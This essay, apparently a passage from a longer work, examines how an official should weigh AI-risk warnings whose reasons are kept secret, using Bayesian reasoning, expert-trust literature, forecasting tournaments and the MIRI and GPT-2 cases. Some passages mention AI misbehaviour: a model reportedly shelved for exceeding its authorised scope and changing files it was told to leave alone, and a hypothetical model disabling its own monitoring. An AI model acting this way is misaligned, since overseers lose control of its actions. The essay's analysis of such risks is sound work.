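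The case for the lower figure is partly about incentives. An AI safety researcher who once supported secrecy about dangerous ideas came to oppose it in all but exceptional cases after seeing how it worked. He argues that people gain status by saying their idea is too dangerous to share, because this implies that the idea is powerful and that they are acting responsibly. Nobody can show that they are wrong, so they have little to lose by making the claim. He compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced stock.

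He didn't think most such people were lying. Someone who believes her idea is dangerous may decide not to pursue it, and then has little reason to spend days checking whether anyone has already tried it. Several times he had heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous, then learned that it had been published years earlier and had worked poorly. Many clever ideas in machine learning also fail when someone tests them, and people who keep an idea secret often never test it.

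He was mainly criticizing secrecy about ideas that might make AI more capable, so his experience is weaker evidence about warnings based on something like a failed safety test, where the researcher has at least run an experiment. It is also one person's experience, and it excludes the ideas that people successfully kept from him, perhaps by not telling him they had a secret at all.

The main reply is that people also withhold their reasons when the hazard is real. A responsible person can freely describe a method for getting past a model's safeguards if it fails, but has a strong reason not to publish it if it works. A hearer who trusts people less whenever they refuse to explain a warning would therefore penalise those who rightly keep dangerous information private. They would have to reveal it or lose their reputation, and some might avoid the subject altogether.

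Both arguments can be right about different kinds of secret. The reply is strongest where the danger is specific and the speaker can test it, as with a software vulnerability, because she is likely to find out if she is wrong. The critic wanted people to claim a hazard only when they had strong evidence that an idea worked on real systems at scale. This standard would exclude many bad ideas, but also warnings about systems that nobody has built yet. An early rocket component would not improve an aeroplane, so testing it on one would not show its importance.

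The reasons for secrecy may also be secret. Suppose the official asks what kind of harm disclosure would cause, and the researcher says she can't tell him that either. She could be right, since explaining why an idea is dangerous may require describing it. But she can usually say something, such as comparing it to a historical case or giving a made-up example with the same structure. Suppose 10 per cent of people who withhold the grounds for a true warning also refuse to explain the secrecy, compared with 30 per cent of those whose warning is false. The official's credence would drop again, from 23 to about 9 per cent.

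A partial explanation can also mislead. If the researcher has five reasons for secrecy and can state only three, the official may think he has heard her whole case and find it weak. She can avoid this by telling him she has other reasons she can't state.

### Do people overrate secret information?

People may not make these adjustments in practice. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, studied whether people follow a rule of thumb that secret information is better information.

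In the first experiment in *How secrecy can distort data* (2013), psychologists recruited 97 Americans online and asked them to act as advisers to the State Department. Each participant read one good fact and one bad fact about each of four foreign politicians, then rated from 1 to 5 how far the United States should support them. The psychologists told some participants that the bad facts had been classified and the good ones public, and told the others the reverse. Support averaged 2.53 when the bad facts were described as classified and 3.01 when the good facts were, so participants gave more weight to the facts they thought had been secret.

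The second experiment used two real policy papers from 1995 about a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the State Department's paper supported American intervention to stop the sale and the National Security Council's opposed it. Fifty-six students read both papers, and each saw only one marked as formerly secret. *How secrecy can distort data* reports that students who thought the Council's paper had been secret rated its quality at 8 out of 11 on average, while those who thought it had always been public gave it 6.89.

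In the third experiment, people read a 1978 Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to the psychologists' own account, quoted in the blog post *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013), those who believed the memo had been secret thought it more useful, important and accurate. They also thought the Council had acted more wisely in relying on it. This last result may be the most worrying for people who hear AI warnings, because it suggests that secrecy can improve people's opinion of a decision as well as of the information behind it.

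In The New York Times, the psychologists wrote that people "tend to inflate the value" of secret information simply because it is secret. Their experiments show that the "secret" label changed people's ratings, but the change may not have been a mistake. Several readers who commented on *Secret Information Is More Trusted* pointed out that officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read their work. The writer of a secret paper can also use both secret and public sources. Participants who knew little about fighter jets could reasonably have taken the label as a clue. To show that they overrated the secret papers, someone would have to compare the accuracy of secret and public papers in general.

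The experiments also differ from the official's situation. The participants could read the information and judge it for themselves, and the label still influenced them, but the official sees only a conclusion. He might rely on the secrecy even more because he has little else to go on, or he might resent it. *The Secrecy Heuristic* covers only American foreign policy, where secret papers come from government bodies that people may assume are well informed. They may not assume the same of a lone researcher.

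Some evidence comes closer to his position. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on statements by unnamed officials about military action and argues that such statements can increase public support because people infer the policy is succeeding. Anonymous reassurance from inside an AI company might have a similar effect.

Secrecy can also make people suspicious. In experiments with government documents, participants who saw what looked like blacked-out passages were more likely to believe in a conspiracy than those who read the same text with no sign of redaction. So the public may be too impressed by secrecy in some cases and too alarmed by it in others. The official can guard against both errors by first rating the claim as if the researcher had said nothing about secrecy, then deciding separately whether the refusal to explain should raise or lower that rating.

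### When the argument itself may be flawed

Suppose the researcher says that, based on her secret argument, the chance of a catastrophe is 90 per cent. The official shouldn't simply adopt her figure, even if he is sure she is honest, because her argument may contain a mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem for risks with very high stakes. When an expert calculates a probability, they argued, she is really giving the probability on the assumption that her argument is watertight. It may not be, because the underlying theory is wrong, because she has modelled the problem badly, or because she has made a slip in the arithmetic. The hearer needs to combine two possibilities:

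P(danger) = P(danger if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(danger if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has an even chance of being sound, and the official would go back to his original 10 per cent if he learned that it was flawed, his new probability is (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.5), or 50 per cent.

The official shouldn't fall back to zero, because a flawed argument for a danger does not show that there is no danger. But if capable people have spent years looking for a sound argument and have produced only flawed ones, he might reasonably go below 10 per cent.

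The chance that the argument is sound has to be the chance after hearing its conclusion, and it is easy to use the earlier value by mistake. The two differ because an argument for a surprising conclusion is more likely to contain a mistake than an argument for an ordinary one by the same person. In the earlier example, the researcher had a 50 per cent chance of tracking the truth before she spoke, but only a 25 per cent chance once she had warned. Putting 25 per cent into the formula gives (1 × 0.25) + (0.1 × 0.75), which is the same 32.5 per cent as before. Putting in 50 per cent gives 55 per cent, which is much too high.

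Ord and colleagues focused mainly on reassuring calculations, using the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Even a small chance of a flawed argument can greatly raise a very low risk estimate. Suppose a developer says that its unpublished safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. The official thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the safety case is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 1 per cent. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which makes the risk about a hundred times what the developer claimed.

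He could be more confident in the one-in-a-million figure if he could look for flaws himself or knew that hostile critics had looked and found none. When the developer withholds the safety case, he has no good way to get his estimate of the chance of a flaw down to one in a million. An unexplained claim that a risk is tiny can therefore show that the risk is probably low, but rarely that it is as low as the developer says.

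### Is evidence that evidence exists itself evidence?

The official has only the researcher's word that she has evidence about the systems. Hardwig would not have called her word evidence about the systems, but the philosopher Richard Feldman defended the principle that evidence of evidence is evidence. On this view, someone with good reason to think that evidence for a claim exists has some reason to believe the claim.

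Branden Fitelson, another philosopher, objected that this isn't always true. Suppose someone draws a card at random from a pack and tells you that it is black. This doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If the card is the ace of spades, it is certainly an ace. Yet the chance that it is an ace stays the same (4 in 52 before, 2 in 26 after), because the news also rules out the two red aces.

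William Roche identified a condition under which the principle does hold. Here the first piece of evidence is the researcher's report, and the second is the experimental result she says she has. The condition is that if the official already knew for certain whether the result existed, he would learn nothing more about the danger from her report. Philosophers then say that the result "screens off" the report. If this condition holds, and her report makes the result more likely, and the result makes the danger more likely, then her report must make the danger more likely too. The card example doesn't meet this condition, because even if you knew that the card was not the ace of spades, learning that it was black would still lower the chance of an ace.

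A report of a result is usually weaker evidence than the result itself. Suppose the researcher's experiment would give a worrying result 80 per cent of the time if the systems were dangerous and 10 per cent if they were safe. The likelihood ratio is 8, so anyone who saw the result could raise their probability of danger from 10 to 47 per cent. The official only hears her say that she got it. Suppose she always reports a worrying result when she gets one, but also reports one 20 per cent of the time when she doesn't, perhaps because she misread the data. She would then report a worrying result 84 per cent of the time if the systems were dangerous and 28 per cent if they were safe. The ratio drops to 3, and the official's probability rises only to 25 per cent.

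The condition can fail in ordinary life. If a prosecutor tells the jury only that the defendant owns a coat like the burglar's, she has given them some evidence of guilt. But they may reasonably think she would have mentioned fingerprint evidence if she had it. Similarly, if a researcher who could have cited any of fifty secret experiments cites only a single minor one, the official may become less worried than before.

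It also matters what the researcher means by "evidence". A developer that runs 300 safety tests on a model will probably see a few bad results even if the model is safe. If she says only that there is evidence of danger, she may be referring to one of those results. The official needs to know whether her evidence as a whole suggests danger. He could ask whether she has seen the other 299 results, and whether she would still be worried after weighing them properly. She can answer both questions without describing any test.

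Secrecy sometimes leads people to infer evidence that isn't there. Soviet analysts could not make sense of the published economic case for the American Space Shuttle. They assumed that the Americans must have a good reason for such an expensive project, so they suspected a hidden military purpose, and the Soviet Union built a similar shuttle. An official who sees a researcher give up her career to issue a warning may reason the same way. Her sacrifice is good evidence that she believes the warning, but weaker evidence that she has a sound argument for it.

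### Separating what is new from what is already public

Screening off also explains how the official should treat a researcher who has argued in public as well as in private. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the idea in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Once a hearer knows all of an expert's reasons and can judge them, the expert's reputation should add little. If a famous mathematician and an unknown student give you the same proof, and you can follow every line, it doesn't matter who wrote it.

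Yudkowsky accepted that listeners seldom know everything an expert knows, so an expert's authority usually still counts for something. When the researcher withholds her whole argument, the official has only her authority to go on. As she reveals more, he should rely more on the reasoning he can see and less on her authority. If she discloses half of the argument and his adviser finds that half weak, she can't make it stronger by pointing to her reputation.

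Suppose the researcher has published an essay on the danger, and reading it raised the official's probability from 10 to 20 per cent. She then tells him in private that the systems are dangerous but that she can't say why. If he treats this as new evidence and multiplies his odds by 4.3, he reaches 52 per cent. But if her private warning rests entirely on the arguments in her essay, he should stay at about 20 per cent. This double counting is easy to fall into with well-known figures, because their reputations often come from arguments their readers have already taken into account.

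She can help him avoid it by telling him how much the secret part changed her own mind. Suppose she says that she put the danger at 40 per cent before her secret experiment and at 80 per cent afterwards. Her odds went from 2:3 to 4:1, so she treated the experiment as having a likelihood ratio of 6. If the official fully trusted her reading of the experiment, he could apply that ratio to his own 20 per cent and reach 60 per cent. If he thinks there is an even chance that she misread it, and that a misread experiment would leave him at 20 per cent, he should settle at 40 per cent. This lets him use her secret evidence without adopting her opinion of the public arguments, which he may not share.

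## What can reputation and track record show when the reasons are hidden?

The official's calculations depended on how reliable the researcher is, and so far he has had to guess. The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied a similar problem, in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other and cannot judge the subject himself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, listed five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

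1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal qualifications
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

### What withholding removes

Arguments can help a novice directly if he can follow them and see that they support the conclusion. He often can't, because only a specialist could check many of the premises. Goldman thought arguments could also help indirectly. If one expert answers every objection while her opponent leaves several unanswered, the novice can infer that she probably knows more, even though he can't tell whether her answers are right.

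A researcher who states only her conclusion gives the official neither kind of help. Goldman noted that even the indirect kind requires the novice to hear some of the expert's premises. The researcher's critics can also raise objections that she could answer only by revealing what she is withholding, so she may look like the weaker expert in a public debate even if she isn't.

Not hearing the researcher defend her argument may matter less to some hearers than to others. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Grundmann doubts that laypeople learn much from watching experts argue, because a quack may answer objections as fluently as a real expert. Goldman himself warned that a skilled debater can seem better informed than she is. If Grundmann is right, the minister, who knows nothing about AI, loses little. The official's adviser loses much more, because he could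 have judged whether the researcher's answers were good or merely fluent.

### Agreement and qualifications

Grundmann thinks the best guide for laypeople is agreement among scientists. When science works well, scientists are talented and trained, compete with each other and are rewarded for critical thinking, so a view that most of them reach independently is probably correct. But other scientists have not had the chance to criticise a secret argument. Some may share the researcher's conclusion because of public evidence, and others may only be repeating what she told them. Goldman thought such repetition would add no further support.

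Qualifications and senior posts show that other experts once judged the researcher competent. Grundmann distinguishes between being an expert and using that expertise in a particular judgment. Peter Duesberg, for example, was already a famous virologist when he denied that HIV causes AIDS. Other scientists could find the faults in his argument because he published it. If he had kept his reasons secret, outsiders would have had little besides his reputation to judge the claim by.

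The official also needs to ask which skills the researcher's qualifications demonstrate. If she has built several successful AI models, she probably knows how to train them. Her record is weaker evidence that she can predict whether a future system would escape human control, since nobody has yet had the chance to show that skill.

### How much a track record can show

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't assess an expert's claim when she makes it, but he can often check it later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day can see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such claims right probably has some special knowledge, even if the novice never learns what it is. Track records are therefore well suited to judging experts who hide their reasons.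 Grundmann cautions that only some sciences make predictions of this kind, and that laypeople often can't understand the results.

The official also needs to consider how long the record is. Suppose he starts with no idea how often the researcher is right, and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If she has been right *s* times out of *n*, his estimate of the chance that she will be right next time is:

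(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

If the researcher has been right 8 times out of 10, the estimate is 9/12, or 75 per cent. A colleague who has been right 2 times out of 2 gets 3/4, also 75 per cent, but the official has much less evidence about the colleague. If the researcher and the colleague then make one mistake each, the researcher's figure falls to 9/13, or 69 per cent, and the colleague's to 3/5, or 60 per cent.

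The share of correct answers can still hide the rate of false alarms, which mattered so much in the earlier calculations. If nine systems out of ten are safe, someone who calls every system safe will be right 90 per cent of the time without spotting any danger. The official should therefore check the researcher's record separately for systems that turned out to be dangerous and systems that turned out to be safe. He should also give more credit for specific predictions because, as Goldman pointed out, someone guessing can easily get a yes-or-no question right but is unlikely to pick the right medicine from tens of thousands.

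No such record exists for AI catastrophes, because none has happened on the scale the researcher fears. With no resolved cases, the formula gives 1/2, which reflects only the official's initial ignorance. If an AI system wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to check who had predicted it. A successful warning may also leave no evidence that it was right, because if the official stops a dangerous project, he may never learn what it would have done.

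People who said that AI would not cause a catastrophe have been right so far, but this is only weak evidence that they judged the risk correctly. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10 per cent a year and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is about 66 per cent if the first is right and 99.6 per cent if the second is. An official who started out thinking the two were equally likely to be right should, after those four years, still give the first forecaster about a 40 per cent chance of being right. If that forecaster had said that the danger would come only from systems that nobody has built yet, the four years would not count against her.

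People therefore look for substitutes. They can check the researcher's short-range forecasts about AI, such as whether a company would release a certain kind of product within a year, or her predictions about what AI systems would be able to do. These are better evidence for the first half of a typical warning, that a dangerous ability is coming, than for the second, that it will lead to disaster. Suppose the official gives the ability a 50 per cent chance of arriving and puts the chance of catastrophe if it does at 10 per cent, which makes the overall risk 5 per cent. If her excellent record on capabilities persuades him to raise the first figure to 90 per cent, the overall risk rises only to 9 per cent.

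The official could also look at her judgments in a nearby field. If she used to work in computer security, he could check how often the weaknesses she reported turned out to be real. This is useful if the same skills carry over, which he has to judge. Huang, in *Track Records*, gives the example of treating success with electric cars as evidence of future success with electric helicopters, and notes that defining a track record so broadly creates its own problems.

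The most comparable track record would be the researcher's own earlier warnings whose reasons she first withheld and later published. If she has none, she could begin a record now by using her secret argument to predict the results of next year's safety tests. A prediction such as "at least one new model will disable its own monitoring" might reveal very little of the argument behind it.

### When a good record misleads

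Even accurate, public track records can mislead people. Huang built a computer model of a scientific community in which each simulated scientist tries to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. At each step, every scientist tosses the coin once, revises their estimate with some random error and predicts the next toss. They can all see how well the others have predicted so far, and most move their estimates towards those of the scientists with the best records. They hear one another's conclusions but not the results of one another's tosses, so they are in much the same position as the official.

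Huang compared these scientists with others who made their estimates without listening to anyone. The ones who listened to the best predictors were less accurate on average. Prestige, which Huang measured by how much the scientists sought one another's opinions, also became a much worse guide to who was right.

The problem was early luck. Suppose a coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time. Under Huang's scoring rule, someone who thinks the figure is 80 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of outscoring someone who has it right after one toss. The chance is still 35 per cent after three tosses, but well under 1 per cent after fifty. By then, however, other scientists in the model had already copied the lucky ones. Once nearly everyone held similar views, no one could tell from their records who was best.

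Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, but only modestly when half of them chose whom to consult at random. Huang cautioned against applying such a simple model directly to real science. An earlier model by Bruner and Holman gave more hopeful results. In that model, scientists slowly learned whom to consult, and the most reliable became the most influential.

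An official who can't test a researcher's judgment repeatedly can still ask when she became well known and what she has predicted since. If she owes her reputation to one surprising prediction about AI, and other experts adopted her views because of it, their later agreement with her doesn't show that she is reliable.

### Does short-range accuracy predict views on catastrophe?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants to compare specialists in global risks with "superforecasters", people who have done very well on short-range questions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction, counting all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed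 most about AI, and few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

The people with the better proven records were less worried, but this is weaker evidence against the warnings than it may seem, because their records covered short-range questions, often in other fields. The specialists also weren't a random sample of experts. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Just over half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

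The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that the organisers could check by mid-2025. Specialists forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters had almost the same overall accuracy. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so forecasters could score well with this rule without any insight.

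Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. One test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent probability, and the specialists 8.6 per cent.

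If the official treats the four results as one piece of evidence about which group understands AI progress better, the averages favour the specialists by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for the four tests as though they were independent would give about 65 to 1, which is much too high because a general speed-up in AI would raise all four scores together.

The Institute tested whether participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions was correlated with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore offers little support for dismissing or believing AI warnings on the grounds that good forecasters do. A modest link might still exist, because luck can strongly affect a score on 38 questions and only some of them were about AI.

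Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggested that people may look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. Another possible reason is that the worried and unworried agree about the near future, since they gave similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions. Two people can expect AI systems to get the same test scores next year and still disagree about whether a much more capable system would obey its owners, so the scores won't show who is right.

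The organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, as a substitute for waiting until 2100 to see who was right. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have understood the opposing arguments better, or they may only have been good at guessing what other people think.

Expectations of AI have risen since the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, including 60 superforecasters. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they did nine months earlier (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

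Since both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, the official should be wary if an expert's reassurance depends on AI remaining unable to do something for many years. These results are little help in judging a reassurance that depends on a safeguard the expert can't describe.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In his 2022 post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the track record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent figure who had been saying that AI would very probably destroy humanity. Garfinkel worried that some people were giving Yudkowsky's opinion too much weight. Yudkowsky had published many of his arguments, but readers who couldn't judge them still had to decide how far to trust him.

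Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best. Around 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the engineering of molecule-sized machines, to threaten human extinction within about a decade. Soon afterwards, he hoped his own small group might build a transformative AI system on a similar timescale. Garfinkel also criticised his later view that a small team might make a sudden breakthrough and quickly overtake the rest of the world. AI had instead advanced more gradually, with large companies using more and more computing power.

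Critics replied that Yudkowsky had been about 20 when he made the earliest predictions and had since rejected the thinking behind them. They also objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on failures, as he acknowledged. Yudkowsky's defenders thought he also deserved credit for having taken the risks of advanced AI seriously long before most researchers did.

The objection about selection is strong, because three misses could come from four predictions or forty. But it applies equally to admirers who remember only Yudkowsky's successes. His early mistakes are most relevant if his current warning relies on the same habits of thought, such as readily drawing confident conclusions from abstract arguments. Listeners could test this better if they could see how his reasoning had changed.

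A later result favoured Yudkowsky. According to Paul Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave it about 8 per cent. The result is a reason to trust Yudkowsky a little more on the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't settle whether advanced AI would kill everyone.

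### Who gains from the statement?

Goldman noted that novices can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than about other facts that bear on her reliability. He cited a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of reports with drug-company sponsors. This doesn't show that the companies' researchers lied, because interests can influence sincere opinions, and companies may also have sponsored studies of drugs that already looked promising.

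A bias is harder to notice when a whole field shares it. Goldman worried that researchers might exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. Organisations that warn about AI risk may raise more money if people are frightened, while AI companies can sell more if people feel safe. The official therefore has some reason to discount claims that serve the side making them, and a second opinion from the same side may have the same bias.

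A statement is usually more convincing when making it goes against the speaker's own interests. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's new model is dangerous, and that the company would shelve half of its dangerous models for safety reasons but only 5 per cent of its safe ones. If it shelves this model, his estimate should rise to about 53 per cent. But suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that the company would shelve any model for a commercial reason and call it a safety decision. It would then shelve 60 per cent of dangerous models and 24 per cent of safe ones, and his estimate should rise only to about 22 per cent.

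According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders can learn from this what kind of failure occurred, which is more than they would learn from a bare claim of danger. To judge how serious the failure was, they would also need to know how often the model exceeded its scope and what it did in those cases.

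The delay probably cost OpenAI sales, so the company had a reason not to invent the problem. But customers may not want to pay for a model that changes files they told it to leave alone, so a company might delay such a model even if it posed no wider danger. It might also fear lawsuits or want a reputation for caution. A company with another strong model on sale loses less by waiting, and a model that seems too dangerous to release may also sound powerful. So the delay is good evidence that OpenAI found a real problem with the model, but much weaker evidence that releasing it would have led to a catastrophe.

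One person can also bear the cost. In September 2026 NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had left before his equity vested. He warned that AI could kill all humans. Leaving early meant giving up a financial reward, which makes it less likely that he gave the warning for money. But people also leave jobs because they are exhausted, disagree with their managers or want to do something else. The shares may also have been worth less to him than to others if he doubted he would live to spend the money.

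As with the researcher who gives up her career, Coxon's departure is better evidence that he was sincere than that he was right. The official also can't tell from Coxon's conclusion and former job whether he had seen something worrying at Anthropic or was relying on public arguments, which the official may already have taken into account.

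## How did earlier AI warnings turn out once they could be checked?

The official would learn most from past AI claims whose makers at first withheld their reasons, but which people could later check against events. Only a few such claims exist. Three of the four cases below are warnings about what AI models could do, and the earliest is a safety organisation's claim that its secret research was going well.

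### MIRI's secret research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stopped publishing most of its work by default. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* explained that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because a release would help safety in a specific way.

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a model to reduce its errors. This produces systems that are hard to understand. MIRI was looking for a different foundation that would let people understand and steer a system from the start. Its executive director, Nate Soares, described this aim but withheld the technical details. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually open a way to attack all the basic problems of AI safety.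 He also wrote that he had solved the original version of a known puzzle, roughly how an AI system could trust a successor it designs, and that a paper on this would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually."

Danger was only one of MIRI's reasons for secrecy. Soares thought that a better understanding of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that it was hard to tell in advance which insights would. Probability theory, for example, cannot sort photographs of cats, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Other discoveries are more like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but does not make computers faster. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they held back from whole areas of thought when they expected to publish, and thought more freely in closed meetings. Soares also believed that writing papers took time and that few outsiders would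 get much from half-formed ideas.

MIRI's silence therefore revealed almost nothing about whether it had found something dangerous, because the rule covered dull results as well as hazardous ones. Soares acknowledged that he expected less feedback from other scientists and expected donors to find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, who thought the step useful if only because it would produce data on what happens when a research group keeps its results private.

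Donors had to decide without that data. One of them discussed MIRI's policy in the 2019 edition of his long yearly review of AI safety charities. He accepted that secret research might be necessary, and that nobody should pressure a charity to publish something hazardous in order to get donations. But he thought a research group might also publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything publishable, because its members enjoyed fooling themselves that they had exciting secrets, or because they were hiding something bad they were doing. MIRI's staff seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work, but he noted that talented, isolated teams have often spent years on pointless projects. He had given to MIRI for many years but did not this time, mainly because of the lack of disclosure, though he also mentioned its large budget.

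A reader who supported MIRI replied that he had never relied on outside experts to check its work, because most of them had shown no interest even when MIRI published everything. He relied on what he could see of how its leaders thought. A recent series of public essays on embedded agency, the study of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, had persuaded him that the technical programme made sense. He also noted that MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release an earlier result, called logical induction. MIRI did publish it, and the result turned out to be real, so MIRI had not been using caution to hide a lack of results in that case.

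The same example also supports the reviewer's position. The reader recalled that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had thought poorly of MIRI's research before it saw the logical induction paper, and another participant recalled that it made a substantial donation because it liked that paper. So at least one outside body had examined MIRI's work and changed its mind. Under the new policy, MIRI might have withheld a result as good as logical induction, and it might also have withheld a string of failures.

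Vanessa Kosoy, whose public work MIRI praised in its 2020 review, was one of several researchers who kept publishing under the policy. Another researcher with MIRI funding, who also published nearly everything, said in the 2019 discussion that donors could fairly judge an organisation on its public output alone, and that keeping some work private should not automatically disqualify it, just as spending money on managers does not. This is a sensible rule for donors, but it gives the secret work no credit. Another problem is that the public work was not representative of MIRI's research as a whole, as *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) made explicit.

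The two sides also disagreed about how much weight to give MIRI's statement that its progress in 2019 was disappointing. The reviewer gave it little, because he thought such statements mostly reflect how much an organisation likes to promote itself. The supporter found it reassuring, because a group that wanted to deceive its donors would more likely have said everything was fine. He added that without such reports he would fear learning years later that the staff had long known the research was doomed.

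In December 2020 Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and some staff were trying to rescue the work while others left. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year on all its activities.

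The one clear prediction in the 2018 announcement, that the research would not die soon, held up poorly over the next two years or so. The supporter was too optimistic in expecting MIRI to make steady progress with more focus than before. But the outcome doesn't prove the reviewer's darker suggestions. Ambitious research often fails, and it can fail without anyone having fooled themselves at the start. Soares also reported the failure himself when he could have said less, which fits the supporter's view of his honesty.

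In 2018 a careful listener should have believed that MIRI's staff were sincere, but raised his estimate of their chance of success only slightly. Researchers are nearly always excited about a project they have just chosen, so he might have expected to hear such enthusiasm from 95 per cent of the programmes that would succeed and 80 per cent of those that would fail. If he had thought that 10 per cent of research programmes this ambitious succeed, the announcement would have raised his estimate to about 12 per cent.

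MIRI's claim that publishing its work could be dangerous was never tested. The work stayed private and mostly failed, so nobody outside can say whether publishing it would have helped anyone build more powerful AI. Outsiders can't learn much from the failure either. A later critic complained that other researchers could not check MIRI's conclusions or avoid its mistakes because it had published no detailed account of what it tried.

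In 2025 Sabien, who worked for MIRI and was giving his own view, wrote that people slightly overestimated how much the organisation had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. He said that this fear led MIRI to adopt closed research, but that it published no complete list of its outputs and spending because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. He described a research push of 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. By his account, donors who attributed all of MIRI's silence to dangerous knowledge were partly wrong.

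### GPT-2

OpenAI gave outsiders far more to judge when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model that was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. The company said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", but it published a much smaller version and a technical paper. According to the digital rights group EFF, it also withheld the training code and the full dataset, on the grounds that bad actors might use the model for disinformation campaigns.

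Experts could examine the claim that GPT-2 wrote unusually well, but they had much less evidence on whether anyone would do serious harm with it. EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised how the company did so and pointed to the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

Many specialists were harsher. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract media attention. Researchers could test the first complaint by reading the paper and trying the small model. The second concerns OpenAI's motives, and a company can enjoy publicity for a danger that is real. The official can expect both kinds of complaint from the researcher's critics, though they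 won't have a paper to read.

MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted the plan people now remember as a "staged release" only in May, when it revised its earlier refusal to release the full model. The version it released in February had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, or about 8 per cent of the full model's 1,558 million. The next version was roughly a quarter of full size, and the one released in August had 774 million parameters, about half. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that the company would probably release the full model in a few months, unless research partners found something worrying or people misused the half-size version. Selected institutions studied the full model in the meantime.

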